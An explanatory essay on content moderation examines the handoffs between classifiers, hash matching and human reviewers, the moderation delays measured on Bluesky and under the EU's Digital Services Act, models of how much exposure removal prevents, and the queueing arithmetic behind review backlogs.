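# Handoffs between software and human reviewers in content moderation: delay, responsibility and accountability

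## How posts pass between software and human reviewers

Content moderation means enforcing an online platform's rules, and the law, on what its users post. On the largest platforms, software compares or scores posts within seconds of upload. People review the small share that software or other users flag, and their decisions may come hours or weeks later. A handoff is any point where a task passes between software and a person.

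Most platforms publish posts on upload and check them afterwards, an approach that Gillespie (2018) calls "publish-then-filter" in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*. Platforms can therefore take a post down only after it is public, and most handoffs concern material that users can already see.

One video on Facebook went through nearly every step. On 16 May 2023 a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a speech that a politician had given in parliament the day before. He described a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding. He also recalled having said that Pakistan would not heal until it hanged public officials, including the military, and he counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times. These details come from *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews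 moderation decisions at Meta, Facebook's owner. The case shows Meta's practice in 2023; in January 2025 the company announced changes to its moderation policies, starting in the United States.

### Matching and scoring

Two kinds of software check an upload. One, matching, recognises copies of material already judged to break the rules. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that the platform converts each known item into a hash, a string of data that serves as its fingerprint, and compares the hash of every upload with the stored list. Cryptographic hashes are unsuitable because changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different string, so a watermark would defeat the check. Platforms generally use looser methods instead. The best suited is perceptual hashing, which fingerprints features that people notice, such as corners in an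 image or frequencies over time in a recording, and gives similar files similar hashes. But this looseness lets someone doctor a banned image until its hash equals that of a harmless one, such as a company logo. Once the doctored image is on the list, the software will catch the logo too.

Matching had a very public test in March 2019, when a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook took the stream down after the authorities reported it, but copies had already spread. Within hours, the company added hashes of about 800 versions to a database it shared with Google, Twitter and Microsoft. Facebook counted at least 1.5 million attempts to upload the video in the first 24 hours. Software blocked about 1.2 million of them before the video appeared, but about 300,000 got through.

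Posts with no earlier copy go to a classifier, a model that sorts new material into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled as, say, offensive or not offensive, and it learns the statistical patterns that separate the two. It gives each post a classifier score, an estimate of how likely the post is to break a given rule. Early systems searched for banned words instead. They wrongly flagged harmless words that contain a rude one, and missed most of the context that determines whether a word is acceptable.

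The Oversight Board says only that Meta's "automated systems" flagged the Pakistani video. A classifier is a more likely source of the flags than a match against a bank of known violations, because the speech was only a day old and was unlikely to be in a bank yet, though other copies could have been added to one later.

### Thresholds, reports and the review queue

The simplest way for a platform to act on a post's score is to set two thresholds. If the score is above the higher threshold, software removes the post without human review. If it is between the two, software sends the post to a review queue, the ordered list of posts waiting for a human decision. If it is below the lower threshold, software leaves the post alone. Platforms usually keep these thresholds secret, and Gorwa and colleagues call the companies "cagey" about how their automated moderation works.

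A single threshold would not work well, because it would either delete many harmless posts or send reviewers a large number to check. Gillespie cites a nudity detector, the best of its day, that caught 94 percent of nude images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. Suppose users upload a million images and one in a hundred is nude. The detector finds 9,400 of the 10,000 nude images but also flags 49,500 harmless ones, so about five flags in six are wrong. If the platform removed everything flagged, most of the images it deleted would be harmless. If it sent everything flagged to reviewers, they would have to look at 58,900 images. Automatically removing only the highest-scoring images reduces wrongful deletions, and reviewers check those in the band below. Detectors have improved since 2018, but the same arithmetic applies to any rule that few posts break.

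Posts also reach the queue when users report them. Gillespie describes how little the reporting form conveys. A user who is disgusted or frightened picks a category and subcategory from a menu, and the reviewer receives only those choices, perhaps with a time code. The reviewer may have only seconds for each complaint and usually sees the image or post without its context.

Some reports never reach a person. Reddit's AutoModerator is a bot that a forum's volunteer moderators configure with their own conditions. According to the Reddit description quoted in *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020), it can monitor the queue of reported items and approve or remove them by itself, though human moderators can always override it.

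When software flags a post, it requests a review, but the platform may never act on that request. Meta's software flagged the Pakistani video 45 times between June and September 2023, each time creating a report that sent it for review. Meta's "at-scale" reviewers, the large workforce that makes routine decisions, looked at two of those reports. One reviewer found no violation, and the other found that the video broke the rule against violence and incitement.

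### Decision and appeal

Meta would ordinarily have removed the video after finding a violation, but the outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts by certain accounts an extra round of review, and the video stayed up during that review. Policy and subject-matter experts then cleared it. Meta's rule made an exception for posts that quote a threat to inform others about it, and the news outlet had shared ten minutes of the speech under a caption that did not endorse it. The experts also read the talk of hanging as political rhetoric. According to Meta's page on the case, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the company would probably have left the video up as newsworthy even without the exception.

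Meta told the Board that distinguishing a credible threat from heated rhetoric is difficult at scale, and that it reached this reading only after the case had gone to its expert teams. The reviewers were split even though their internal guidelines already contained the exception. Users could not see the exception until Meta added it to the public version of the rule in December 2023.

Final appeals usually start with a user who objects to a decision. In this case Meta itself referred the matter to the Board, because it found the conflict between safety and free expression hard to settle. The Board took the case on 9 January 2024 and upheld Meta's decision on 4 April, almost eleven months after the outlet had posted the video and eight weeks after the election that made the speech topical.

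### How human decisions return to the software

Reviewers' decisions on individual posts also help software moderate later ones. If a reviewer finds that an image breaks the rules, the platform can add its hash to the matching bank, and software will then remove every copy. The platform can also use posts that reviewers have labelled to train the next classifier.

One mistaken judgement can affect many posts this way. *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, an unofficial copy of a news report from The Verge, describes a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man with batons. The cartoon had got into Meta's matching bank, so the system flagged it for removal whenever anyone posted it. Of the users affected, 215 appealed, and 98 percent of them won. Human reviewers had corrected the same error about 210 times, one post at a time, but none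 of those corrections reached the software, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

Something similar may have happened in Pakistan. Unless an at-scale reviewer cleared the video at the very end of the three months, Meta's software kept flagging it after a person had passed it. It is also unclear what a classifier could have learned from the episode, since two reviewers had given the same file opposite labels. The experts' verdict rested partly on who had posted the video and why, so a model trained on the words alone might learn to treat calls to hang officials as acceptable from anyone. The Board's rules raise the same difficulty, because they require Meta to assess whether it can apply a ruling to "identical content with parallel context". After matching software finds identical content, somebody still has to judge whether the context is parallel.

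### What counts as a handoff

Four kinds of handoff have now come up:

- Software flags a post and passes it to a reviewer, as Meta's did with the Pakistani video.
- A user reports a post and software sorts or decides the report, as Reddit's AutoModerator can.
- Software removes a post, the user appeals, and a person decides, as happened with the Colombian cartoon.
- A person labels a post and the label goes into a matching bank or a training set, where it shapes decisions about other posts.

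People often describe systems with handoffs as having a "human in the loop", but strictly the term means that a person can intervene in every decision a system makes. It describes the system as a whole, and a platform can have many handoffs and still fall far short of it. At-scale reviewers were in the loop for only two of the 45 reports on the Pakistani video, and there was no person in the loop for each of the 1.2 million blocked copies of the Christchurch footage. Escalation is also different from a handoff between software and a reviewer, because it moves a case from one person to another who has more time, knowledge or authority. The Pakistani video, for example, went to Meta's experts and from them to the Board.

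The word "handoff" has a wider meaning in the study of technology. *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020), by Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as the replacement of one type of component by another in a system made of people and machines, as when AI takes over the labelling of images. Mulligan and Nissenbaum argue that different types of component work, and work together, in different ways, and that those differences affect which values the system serves. In their view, an engineer may be able to replace a component with one that does the same job and leave the rest of the system as it was, but the replacement can still change those values.

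*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that a handoff changed the function itself, but only for a single case outside moderation. Abdu and colleagues use the five elements that the model directs an analyst to examine: what the system and its parts do, what the parts are, where they connect, how they act on one another, and what triggered the change. They apply these to the US Census Bureau, which must keep individual answers confidential. In earlier censuses, the Bureau's statisticians suppressed or swapped individual records but published certain figures, such as the population of each census block, exactly as counted. For 2020, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the data. A single adjustable number now set the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, computer scientists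 joined the work, and the method altered the reported population of every area smaller than a state. Confidentiality was still the official task, but Abdu and colleagues conclude that the switch had "altered the very function of disclosure avoidance".

Whether the same holds for moderation depends on how one describes the function. If it is described as finding posts that break the rules, reviewers and classifiers do the same job. A more detailed description shows a difference, because the reviewer judges whether this speaker is threatening anyone, while the classifier measures how closely the post resembles others that people once labelled as threats. The two usually agree, but they disagree when a post has the wording of a threat without being one, as the Pakistani speech did on Meta's and the Board's reading. The weaker claim does not depend on how the function is described. Even if software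 and reviewers reached the same verdict on every post, a system that blocks an upload in advance would still differ from one that removes it after complaints in who sees the post and who has to object.

Handoffs also differ in which part of the work changes hands. In *Allocating Responsibility in Content Moderation*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2021) argue that moderation is a set of subfunctions, each involving particular values. For the Pakistani video, Meta had assigned software to find suspect posts and people to judge them. For copies of the Christchurch video, software did both the finding and the judging.

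### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

In proactive moderation, the platform starts the process without waiting for a report. Reactive moderation starts with a report from a user, an authority or another outsider. Who starts the process is separate from when it happens and whether software or a person decides. Proactive moderation can therefore involve human reviewers or take place after publication, and reactive moderation can be automated.

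| Case | What started it | Timing | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked copies of the Christchurch video | The platform's own check | Before publication | Software |
| The speech in Pakistan's parliament | The platform's own flags | After publication | People |
| A reported comment that AutoModerator removes | A user's report | After publication | Software |
| A site where a moderator reads each contribution before it appears | The platform's own check | Before publication | A person |

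The Pakistani case was proactive, but it began weeks after publication and ended with human reviewers. AutoModerator can settle a reactive case with no person involved after the report. People can check posts before publication without software, but not at the volume of a large platform. Gillespie uses the term "proactive review" only for checking posts before publication, so his remark that it is practically impossible at scale does not apply to proactive moderation in the broader sense.

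Reactive moderation almost always comes after publication, because users cannot report a post that they cannot see. Shared hash databases are a partial exception, because one company's discovery of a file, or an authority's report to it, can lead another company to block that file even though none of its own users has seen it.

### From reactive to proactive work

Automated moderation is older than the large platforms. Gorwa and colleagues trace it to USENET, an early network of discussion groups, where in 1993 somebody accidentally released a filter called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation. Wikipedia later came to depend on bots to fight vandalism.

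The commercial platforms nevertheless began with people answering complaints. Facebook relied on Harvard student volunteers until the backlog reached tens of thousands, and made its first permanent hire for moderation in late 2005, almost eighteen months after its launch. Gillespie reports that in 2009, 150 of its 850 employees handled moderation "one click at a time". Facebook and other platforms then passed most of the front-line work to contractors. As late as 2014, Twitter claimed that a member of its trust and safety team reviewed every user report, which Gillespie finds hard to believe.

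By then, platforms had too many posts for this way of working. Del Harvey, who ran trust and safety at Twitter, said in 2014 that a one-in-a-million event happened there 500 times a day, which implies about 500 million tweets daily. She calculated that if 99.999 percent of them were harmless, about 150,000 a month would still pose a risk. Hiring more reviewers speeds up responses to complaints but doesn't find harmful posts that nobody has reported. A platform has to search for those, and only software can search 500 million posts a day.

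Software took over the work of finding posts that might break the rules before it made many of the decisions about them. In May 2016 the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook's systems were flagging more offensive photos than its users did. Gillespie points out that the software was sending these photos to people for review, not removing them as some of the press assumed. Three years later YouTube attributed 98 percent of its removals for violent extremism to machine-learning flags. Facebook had meanwhile improved its classifiers for hate speech in Burmese, and takedowns that began with an automated flag rose by 39 percent in six months. Gorwa and colleagues take these figures, which come from the companies themselves, as evidence of how large a role automation had come to play. The figures cover only what the software caught, not what it missed or flagged wrongly.

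Governments also put pressure on platforms. Bloch-Wehba discusses a group of laws, including Germany's Network Enforcement Act and the EU's Copyright Directive, that require faster removal, in some cases within 24 hours, and let platforms choose the method. Such deadlines favour software, but they cannot have started the shift to software, because Facebook's software was producing more flags than its users before any of these laws was in force.

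## How long moderation takes and how many people see a post first

Moderation delay is the time between a user publishing a post and the platform acting on it. It consists of detection time, which lasts until software flags the post or somebody reports it, and decision time, which lasts from then until the platform acts, including any wait in the review queue. Detection alone can take weeks, as it did with the Pakistani video.

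Published figures rarely separate the time before a post is flagged from the time between the flag and the platform's action (decision time), and readers can easily mistake one for the whole delay. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms, requires platforms to publish transparency reports. These give the median decision time for notices, which are reports that a post is illegal. The DSA also requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each restriction they impose. Each statement gives the date of the post and the date of the restriction, and the difference between them is the whole moderation delay. The database doesn't include the date of the flag or notice, so outsiders can't split the delay into its two parts.

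The European Commission measures decision time differently, through a "mystery shopping" exercise under its code of conduct on illegal hate speech. For up to six weeks, non-profit and public bodies send notices to the platforms, which have promised to review at least half of them within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when the notice arrives, so a platform could meet this target even if the posts had been up for a year.

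Platforms also publish the share of removals they made before any user reported the post. This statistic doesn't measure how quickly they removed posts, since a video that software finds after a month still counts if nobody reported it in that time.

### Bluesky's public labels

The most detailed measurements come from Bluesky, a social network that had about 41 million users at the end of 2025 and publishes its moderation actions as a stream. Bluesky moderates mostly by attaching labels to posts, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, puts a warning in front of it or only displays the label.

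Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels from all of 2025 and retrieved the posts behind 10.6 million of them. After discarding posts with impossible or backdated creation times, they measured how long after each post's creation Bluesky applied the label. This delay includes both the time to detect a post and the time to decide on it. The last column of the table, taken from Bluesky's own transparency report, gives the share of each label that moderators applied by hand.

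| Label | Median delay | Delay at the 95th percentile | Applied by hand, according to Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| porn | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds | 1% |
| nudity | 8.1 seconds | 32 days | 18% |
| self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 10.3 days | 8% |
| takedown (removal) | 8.5 hours | 13.8 days | not given |
| rude | 8.4 days | 52.3 days | 100% |
| threat | 10.8 days | 58.7 days | 100% |
| sexual-figurative (sexual art) | 10.8 days | 150.7 days | 0% |
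| intolerant | 13.0 days | 80.4 days | 100% |

The paper's introduction gives a median of 7.1 seconds for "porn", but its results table gives 5.5. The table is more reliable because it shows the whole distribution and the discussion of the results repeats its figure.

Moderation speed depends almost entirely on the kind of rule. The three labels that moderators always apply by hand make up only about 2.5 percent of the 10.6 million, while "porn" and "sexual" make up about 90 percent. A single median for the platform would therefore be a few seconds, and would not show that half of the posts labelled as threats went unlabelled for more than ten days.

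### Why a long delay does not show that a person decided

Singh and colleagues use the delays to infer whether software or a person made each decision. They reason that labels that arrive within seconds and in large numbers are probably automatic, and that labels that take hours or days probably involve people. Bluesky's own account agrees for most labels. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) says that software applied 95 percent of all labels, while moderators applied every "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" label. The delays alone would be much weaker evidence, because a slow decision can be automatic and a delay can build up before anyone has a decision to make.

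A late report can cause a long moderation delay whether software or a person handles it. If a Reddit user reports a week-old comment and AutoModerator removes it at once, the delay is a week, even though no person decided to remove it. Late requests may also explain some of the longest delays on Bluesky. The company runs separate labelling services for a few countries to comply with their laws, and the German one hid a few posts almost a year after publication. Singh and colleagues infer that these services mostly react to outside demands.

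Software can also work through old posts in a batch, for instance after a moderator has added a new hash or rule. Bluesky's takedown labels seem to fit this pattern. Singh and colleagues put them among the labels with more human oversight because of the 8.5-hour median delay. But the middle half of the delays falls between 7.3 and 9.7 hours, a very narrow range for people working through a queue (for "rude" it runs from 1.4 to 15.7 days). Most of the posts were also duplicates, with about 210,000 takedowns covering only about 31,000 distinct records. One or more bulk removals of copied posts would produce both patterns. A person may well have ordered these removals, but no one would have needed to judge each post individually.

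Appeals are a third source of delay, and they probably explain the row for sexual art, where the median is almost eleven days although Bluesky lists none of the labels as manual. Singh and colleagues explain the mismatch with the company's report for the previous year, which says Bluesky mostly applied this label after users appealed against software that had mistaken figurative art for something else. If Bluesky still did this in 2025, people did make these decisions, but the delay was measured from when the artist posted the picture. It therefore included the software's first decision, which may have taken seconds, and the time the artist took to notice the label and appeal.

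Reversals in general are far slower than the automatic labels they correct. Bluesky withdrew about 207,000 post labels in the period that Singh and colleagues studied. The median time from publication to withdrawal was 21 hours for "self-harm", 3.4 days for "sexual" and between 12 and 15 days for "rude" and "intolerant". A "self-harm" label on a harmless picture typically appears within about ten seconds, and Bluesky may never withdraw it. Bluesky says that a person reviews every appeal.

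Neither a short delay nor a long one shows whether software or a person applied a label. Five percent of "rude" labels were applied within 11.7 minutes of the post, and the company says a moderator applied each of these.

### The posts that nobody finds

These medians cover only posts that Bluesky labelled. They leave out harmful posts that neither software nor users found, because those posts have no moderation delay to measure. To estimate how many harmful posts the system misses, Singh and colleagues measured its recall, the share of all harmful posts that it catches. Two of them judged 1,000 random posts against Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled six, giving a recall of 0.222.

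With only 27 posts, the 95 percent confidence interval around that recall is wide, running from about 0.11 to 0.41. The breakdown is still suggestive. Bluesky had caught six of the 10 posts of kinds that software labels, but none of the 17 of kinds that moderators label by hand. Moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported or software has surfaced, so the 8.4-day median for "rude" probably describes a small minority of rude posts.

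Precision, the share of labelled posts that really are harmful, was much better. The researchers agreed with Bluesky's labels on 83.7 percent of 1,000 posts. They had sampled about 111 posts from each of nine labels, regardless of how common the label was, and agreement ranged from 100 percent for "porn" to 51 percent for "rude". Weighting the labels by how often they are used would raise precision to about 95 percent. The result for "rude" may understate the moderators' accuracy, because nearly all of those posts were replies and the researchers judged them without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's staff may have seen.

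Software misses some harmful posts because their scores fall below a set threshold. Bluesky sends every image to an outside company, Hive, whose classifiers score it on 128 visual categories. Fixed rules then turn the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the "self-harm" label. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled image posts, searched 40 million others for the most similar unlabelled post to each, and ran these lookalikes through the rules that Bluesky had published in 2024. The rules left 289 of the lookalikes unflagged, and the researchers judged 36 of those harmful. Of the 36, 22 had a relevant score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold. The other 14 had high scores only in categories that no rule uses.

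Bluesky says it sends lower-confidence flags to moderators, but none of these 36 posts carried a label. A post that scores just below the threshold has to wait for a user's report or some other check, so moderation may take days instead of seconds.

### Illegal content on five large platforms

No other large platform publishes its actions as Bluesky does, so outsiders have to rely on the DSA's database. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, took every statement of reasons from 2024 in which one of five platforms gave illegality as its ground, and calculated the days between the post and the restriction. They then fitted a survival curve to the delays on each platform:

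P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

P(t) is the share of posts still up t days after publication, and τ is the mean delay in days. The formula assumes that a platform removes the same fraction of the remaining posts every day, about 15 percent for TikTok (τ = 6) and about a third of one percent for YouTube (τ = 286). After τ days, 37 percent of the posts are still up. Half are gone after about 0.69τ days, which is roughly four days on TikTok and 198 on YouTube.

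| Platform | Statements in the sample | Fitted mean delay (τ) | Still up after 30 days, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | under 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 90% |

The exponential curve fits reasonably well for short delays. It makes the platforms look faster than they were on long ones, because more posts stayed up for a very long time than the curve predicts. Truong and colleagues therefore call their estimates optimistic.

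The table is misleading as a ranking of the platforms, though. Copyright cases make up 92 percent of YouTube's statements, with a fitted mean of 276 days. For hate speech, the fitted mean is 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. YouTube's privacy cases average 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, presumably because people complain about videos that have been online for a long time. TikTok's own categories range from one day for child endangerment to 54 for fraud. The gap between 6 and 286 days therefore depends a good deal on what people complain about on each platform, and it would be wrong to read it as a difference in how fast the moderators work.

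The sample is also narrow. Platforms attribute more than 99 percent of their restrictions to their own terms of service, which spares them a legal assessment. Truong and colleagues excluded all of these restrictions, which may be much faster than the ones they studied. Like the Bluesky medians, the sample also excludes posts that were never removed.

*Automated Transparency*, an earlier study by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), shows how strongly the choice of posts can affect such averages. It examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, filed by shops and app stores as well as social media. Posts made before the database opened on 25 September had a mean moderation delay of 457.9 days, compared with 3.9 days for newer posts. Kaushal and colleagues suggest that the platforms' practices had matured or that the platforms were preparing for the DSA. But the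 dates alone would produce such a gap. A post made after the launch could be at most nine weeks old when the sample ended, while an older post could usually get into the sample only if it had already been up for weeks. Neither mean is a good estimate of how long a typical harmful post stays online.

Truong and colleagues also selected posts by removal date, though their data have a less sharp cut-off. Their 2024 figures therefore include old posts that somebody found that year, and any errors the platforms made in filling in the forms.

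### How much of the delay comes before a flag or notice

The response times that platforms report are much shorter than these totals. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action in their 2024 transparency reports. In 2022, under earlier German and Austrian laws, platforms reported removing 80 percent of illegal content within 24 hours. If a platform acts within a day of a notice on a post that has been up for weeks, most of those weeks must have passed before the notice. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay probably comes before anyone detects or reports the post.

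More recent figures from TikTok support the same conclusion. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published TikTok's hate speech moderation report under code of conduct* (2026) gives 10 April 2026 as the publication date of the company's report for the second half of 2025. According to Social Media Today, users sent TikTok 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in those six months, covering about 30,128 separate items, and the median time to action was 3.05 hours. The fitted delay for illegal hate speech on TikTok in 2024 was 10 days, which implies a median of about a week. If TikTok responded as quickly in 2024 as it did in 2025, deciding on a user's report typically took a few hours of that week.

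The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different years and cover different groups of posts. The response time covers only what users reported, while the removals in the database also include posts that TikTok found itself. The response time is also a median, and a few very slow decisions could raise a mean without changing the median. TikTok reviewed 88.7 percent of user-flagged content within 24 hours, so about one item in nine waited longer, and the figures don't show how much longer. Still, slow decisions alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between three hours and a week.

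In the same report, 96.3 percent of removals came before any user reported the video. This is consistent with a long detection time, because software can be the first to find a video long after it was posted.

Truong and colleagues want platforms to add the date of detection or notice to each statement of reasons, which would settle the question. At least one moderation tool already keeps such a record. Ozone, which moderators use on the open protocol behind Bluesky, stores every report's history, timestamps each step and marks the automated ones, according to AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone*. These histories would show when a report came in, how long it waited and whether a person closed it, but Bluesky's public stream contains only the resulting labels.

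### How quickly a post finds its audience

How much a delay matters depends on how many people see the post in the meantime. The statements of reasons in the DSA's database don't show this, because they have no field for views, shares or the size of the author's following. Researchers have mostly relied instead on engagement (how users respond to a post) or on models of how posts spread.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and found that posts received 90 percent of their engagement within the first 30 hours. Facebook began to remove older posts nearly a week after the attack. The paper estimated how much engagement those posts would still have drawn, and concluded that the removals had prevented less than 1 percent of it. Engagement is only a stand-in for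 views, since most people who see a post don't respond to it, but there is no obvious reason why views would come much later than engagement.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, turned this into a formula. They borrow from models of epidemics. One harmful post prompts further harmful posts directly, on average n* of them, and each of those prompts more. As long as n* is below 1 the chain dies out, and the expected total, counting the first post, is 1/(1 − n*). The half-life is the time by which a post has drawn half of its direct responses. If the platform removes every harmful post at a fixed age, each post has time to prompt only part of its n* responses. Call that smaller number m. The share of follow-up harm that removal avoids is then

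(n* − m) / (1 − m)

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated the inputs from about 758,000 tweets on two hashtags in the second half of 2022. For #climatescam, n* was 0.75 and the half-life only 7.5 minutes, yet in their model removal at 24 hours still avoids 29 percent of the harm. Removal cuts the direct responses to each post only from 0.75 to about 0.65, but the reduction is repeated at every link of the chain, so the total that one post leads to falls from four to about 2.8. For #americafirst, n* was 0.44 and the half-life 14 minutes, and removal at 24 hours avoids 13 percent. Moderation helps more on the more contagious topic, even though its posts age faster.

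Acting sooner would prevent more of the harm. With a delay of one hour, the same formula puts the share prevented on the two topics at about 47 and 23 percent, so more than half of the harm on each would still have happened.

These results depend heavily on how quickly responses are assumed to decline. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that responses follow a power law, with a burst at the start and then a long trickle, so that about 14 percent of the direct responses to a #climatescam post arrive after the first day. If responses halved every 7.5 minutes, almost none would arrive after the first day, and removing a post then would achieve nothing. The trickle is at least plausible, since Goldstein and colleagues found that a tenth of Facebook engagement arrived after 30 hours. The model also assumes that harmful posts spread like others on the same topic, and that the platform removes every harmful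 follow-up post at the same age as the first. The recall figures from Bluesky suggest that the second assumption is optimistic. Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as the European deadline, but the DSA sets no fixed time limit.

### What removal achieved in a simulation

Truong and colleagues then simulated the effect of the delays they had measured. Their model has 10,006 accounts linked by about 1.8 million follower relationships, both taken from Twitter data. At each step an account may post something new, reshare a message from its feed or do nothing, and it is more likely to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About one new message in a hundred is illegal. At each step the platform removes an illegal message with a fixed probability derived from τ, and a removed message disappears from every feed. They ran the model 70 times for each setting and compared the results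 with 70 runs in which the platform removed nothing.

They tracked three outcomes: prevalence (the share of messages in people's feeds that are illegal), impressions (the number of times users see an illegal message) and reach (the number of users who see at least one).

- With a mean delay below nine hours, removal cut all three by about 95 to 100 percent.
- With a mean delay of one day, it cut impressions and reach by only about 60 percent.
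- The reduction in prevalence shrank more slowly as the delay grew, but with a mean delay of 46 days it had become negligible.

All five platforms have fitted delays of more than a day. The delays for TikTok and Facebook are in the range where removal still lowers prevalence somewhat, but the simulation shows no significant effect for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

The results held when Truong and colleagues varied the amount of illegal content, its concentration among a few accounts and the structure of the network. Some other assumptions were harder to test. The model assumes that illegal messages are exactly as appealing as legal ones, so it understates the damage from delay if real illegal messages are more engaging. Its users never change what they post in response to removals, and they see only messages from accounts they follow, whereas real platforms also recommend posts from strangers.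 The model also assumes that every illegal message is equally easy to detect. On a real platform, more people might report a widely seen post, so the posts with the largest audiences may come down sooner than average, which would reduce exposure for any given mean delay.

The two models differ most on quick removal. Nine hours was enough to prevent nearly all exposure in the simulation, but in Schneider and Rizoiu's formula, removal at nine hours avoids only about a third of the follow-up posts on #climatescam. Part of the difference is that Truong and colleagues count views and messages in feeds, while Schneider and Rizoiu count new harmful posts. Nine hours is also an average in the simulation, where many messages are removed much sooner, whereas the formula assumes every post is removed at exactly that age. The rest of the difference probably comes from how fast posts spread. Schneider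 and Rizoiu fitted that speed to real conversations, in which half of the responses came within minutes. Truong and colleagues calibrated how often accounts post but not how quickly a single post draws responses. It is therefore risky to use the simulation's nine hours as a target for a platform where posts spread quickly.

A delay of 46 days matters more on some platforms than on others, because posts lose their audience at different rates. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 24 minutes for a post on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A YouTube video removed after two weeks may still have had a good part of its audience to come, while a Facebook post of that age has very little left. In the audit, YouTube's 286 days come to about 33 half-lives, Instagram's 87 days to about 104, and Facebook's 31 days to more than 400. YouTube, the slowest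 platform in the table, is therefore the best of the three by this measure, but even 33 half-lives is far too late to keep illegal content from most of the people who would see it.

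## Why review queues form and which posts wait longest

A review queue can form even when reviewers have enough total time for all their work, because flags and reports arrive in bursts and some posts take much longer to judge than others. Reviewers can't work ahead on posts that haven't been flagged yet, so idle time in a quiet period doesn't shorten the queue in the next busy one.

### The arithmetic of waiting

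Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects the number of posts in a queue with the time they spend there:

L = λW

Here λ is the average number of posts that arrive per hour, W is the average time in hours from a post's arrival to the decision on it, and L is the average number of posts waiting or under review. If 90 posts arrive per hour and each is decided six minutes (0.1 hours) after it arrives, an average of nine posts are waiting or under review. The law applies to any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order reviewers work in. A platform that published its average backlog and hourly intake would therefore reveal its average decision time.

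Finding W itself takes some assumptions. In the simplest random queue, posts arrive independently of each other, review times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and the whole team works like one very fast reviewer who decides on μ posts per hour. The mean time in the system is then

W = 1/(μ − λ)

It depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ. The table shows the result for an invented team that can review 100 posts an hour.

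| Posts arriving per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Mean time to a decision | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 5 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 hour | 99 |
| 100 or more | none | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If a team can review 100 posts an hour, a 10% rise in arrivals, from 90 posts an hour to 99, makes the delay ten times as long. Cutting the team's capacity to 91 while arrivals stay at 90 would have the same effect. The longer delay may not appear at once, because a queue this close to its limit takes weeks to settle at its long-run average.

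A surge in posts causes delays that last long after it ends. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 posts an hour, and 150 an hour arrive for four hours, perhaps on an election night. The queue grows by 50 an hour, so about 200 posts are waiting when the surge ends. If arrivals then return to 90 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only ten posts an hour and takes about 20 hours to clear. If reviewers take posts in order of arrival, the last post of the surge waits about two hours, and a post that arrives ten hours later still waits about one. If arrivals return to 99 an hour instead of 90, the backlog takes about 200 hours to clear, more than eight days.

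### How Facebook divided its queues

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually detailed account of how a large platform organises content review. It describes a simulator, built by Facebook staff, that replays past posts, reviewers' working hours and view counts so that the company could test a change before making it.

Facebook's system divides review work into jobs, each of which is a task to review one piece of content. A user's report or a classifier's flag creates a job. A report on a whole page can create separate jobs for individual posts on it, and two reports on the same post can create two jobs. Each job goes into a queue of similar ones, such as suspected hate speech from one region, and reviewers can take jobs only from queues that match their skills and languages. A job can move to another queue if no available reviewer has the right language, or return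 to the queue for another look later, as can happen with videos.

Dividing the work this way lengthens some of the waits. If ten reviewers each handle ten posts an hour and 90 posts arrive each hour, a post waits about four minutes on average before a reviewer opens it, under the same assumptions about randomness as before. One reviewer who receives nine posts an hour is just as busy, but posts wait 54 minutes on average because a slow case holds up everything behind it. So users of a language with few reviewers can expect longer waits even if the platform staffs that language in proportion to its posts.

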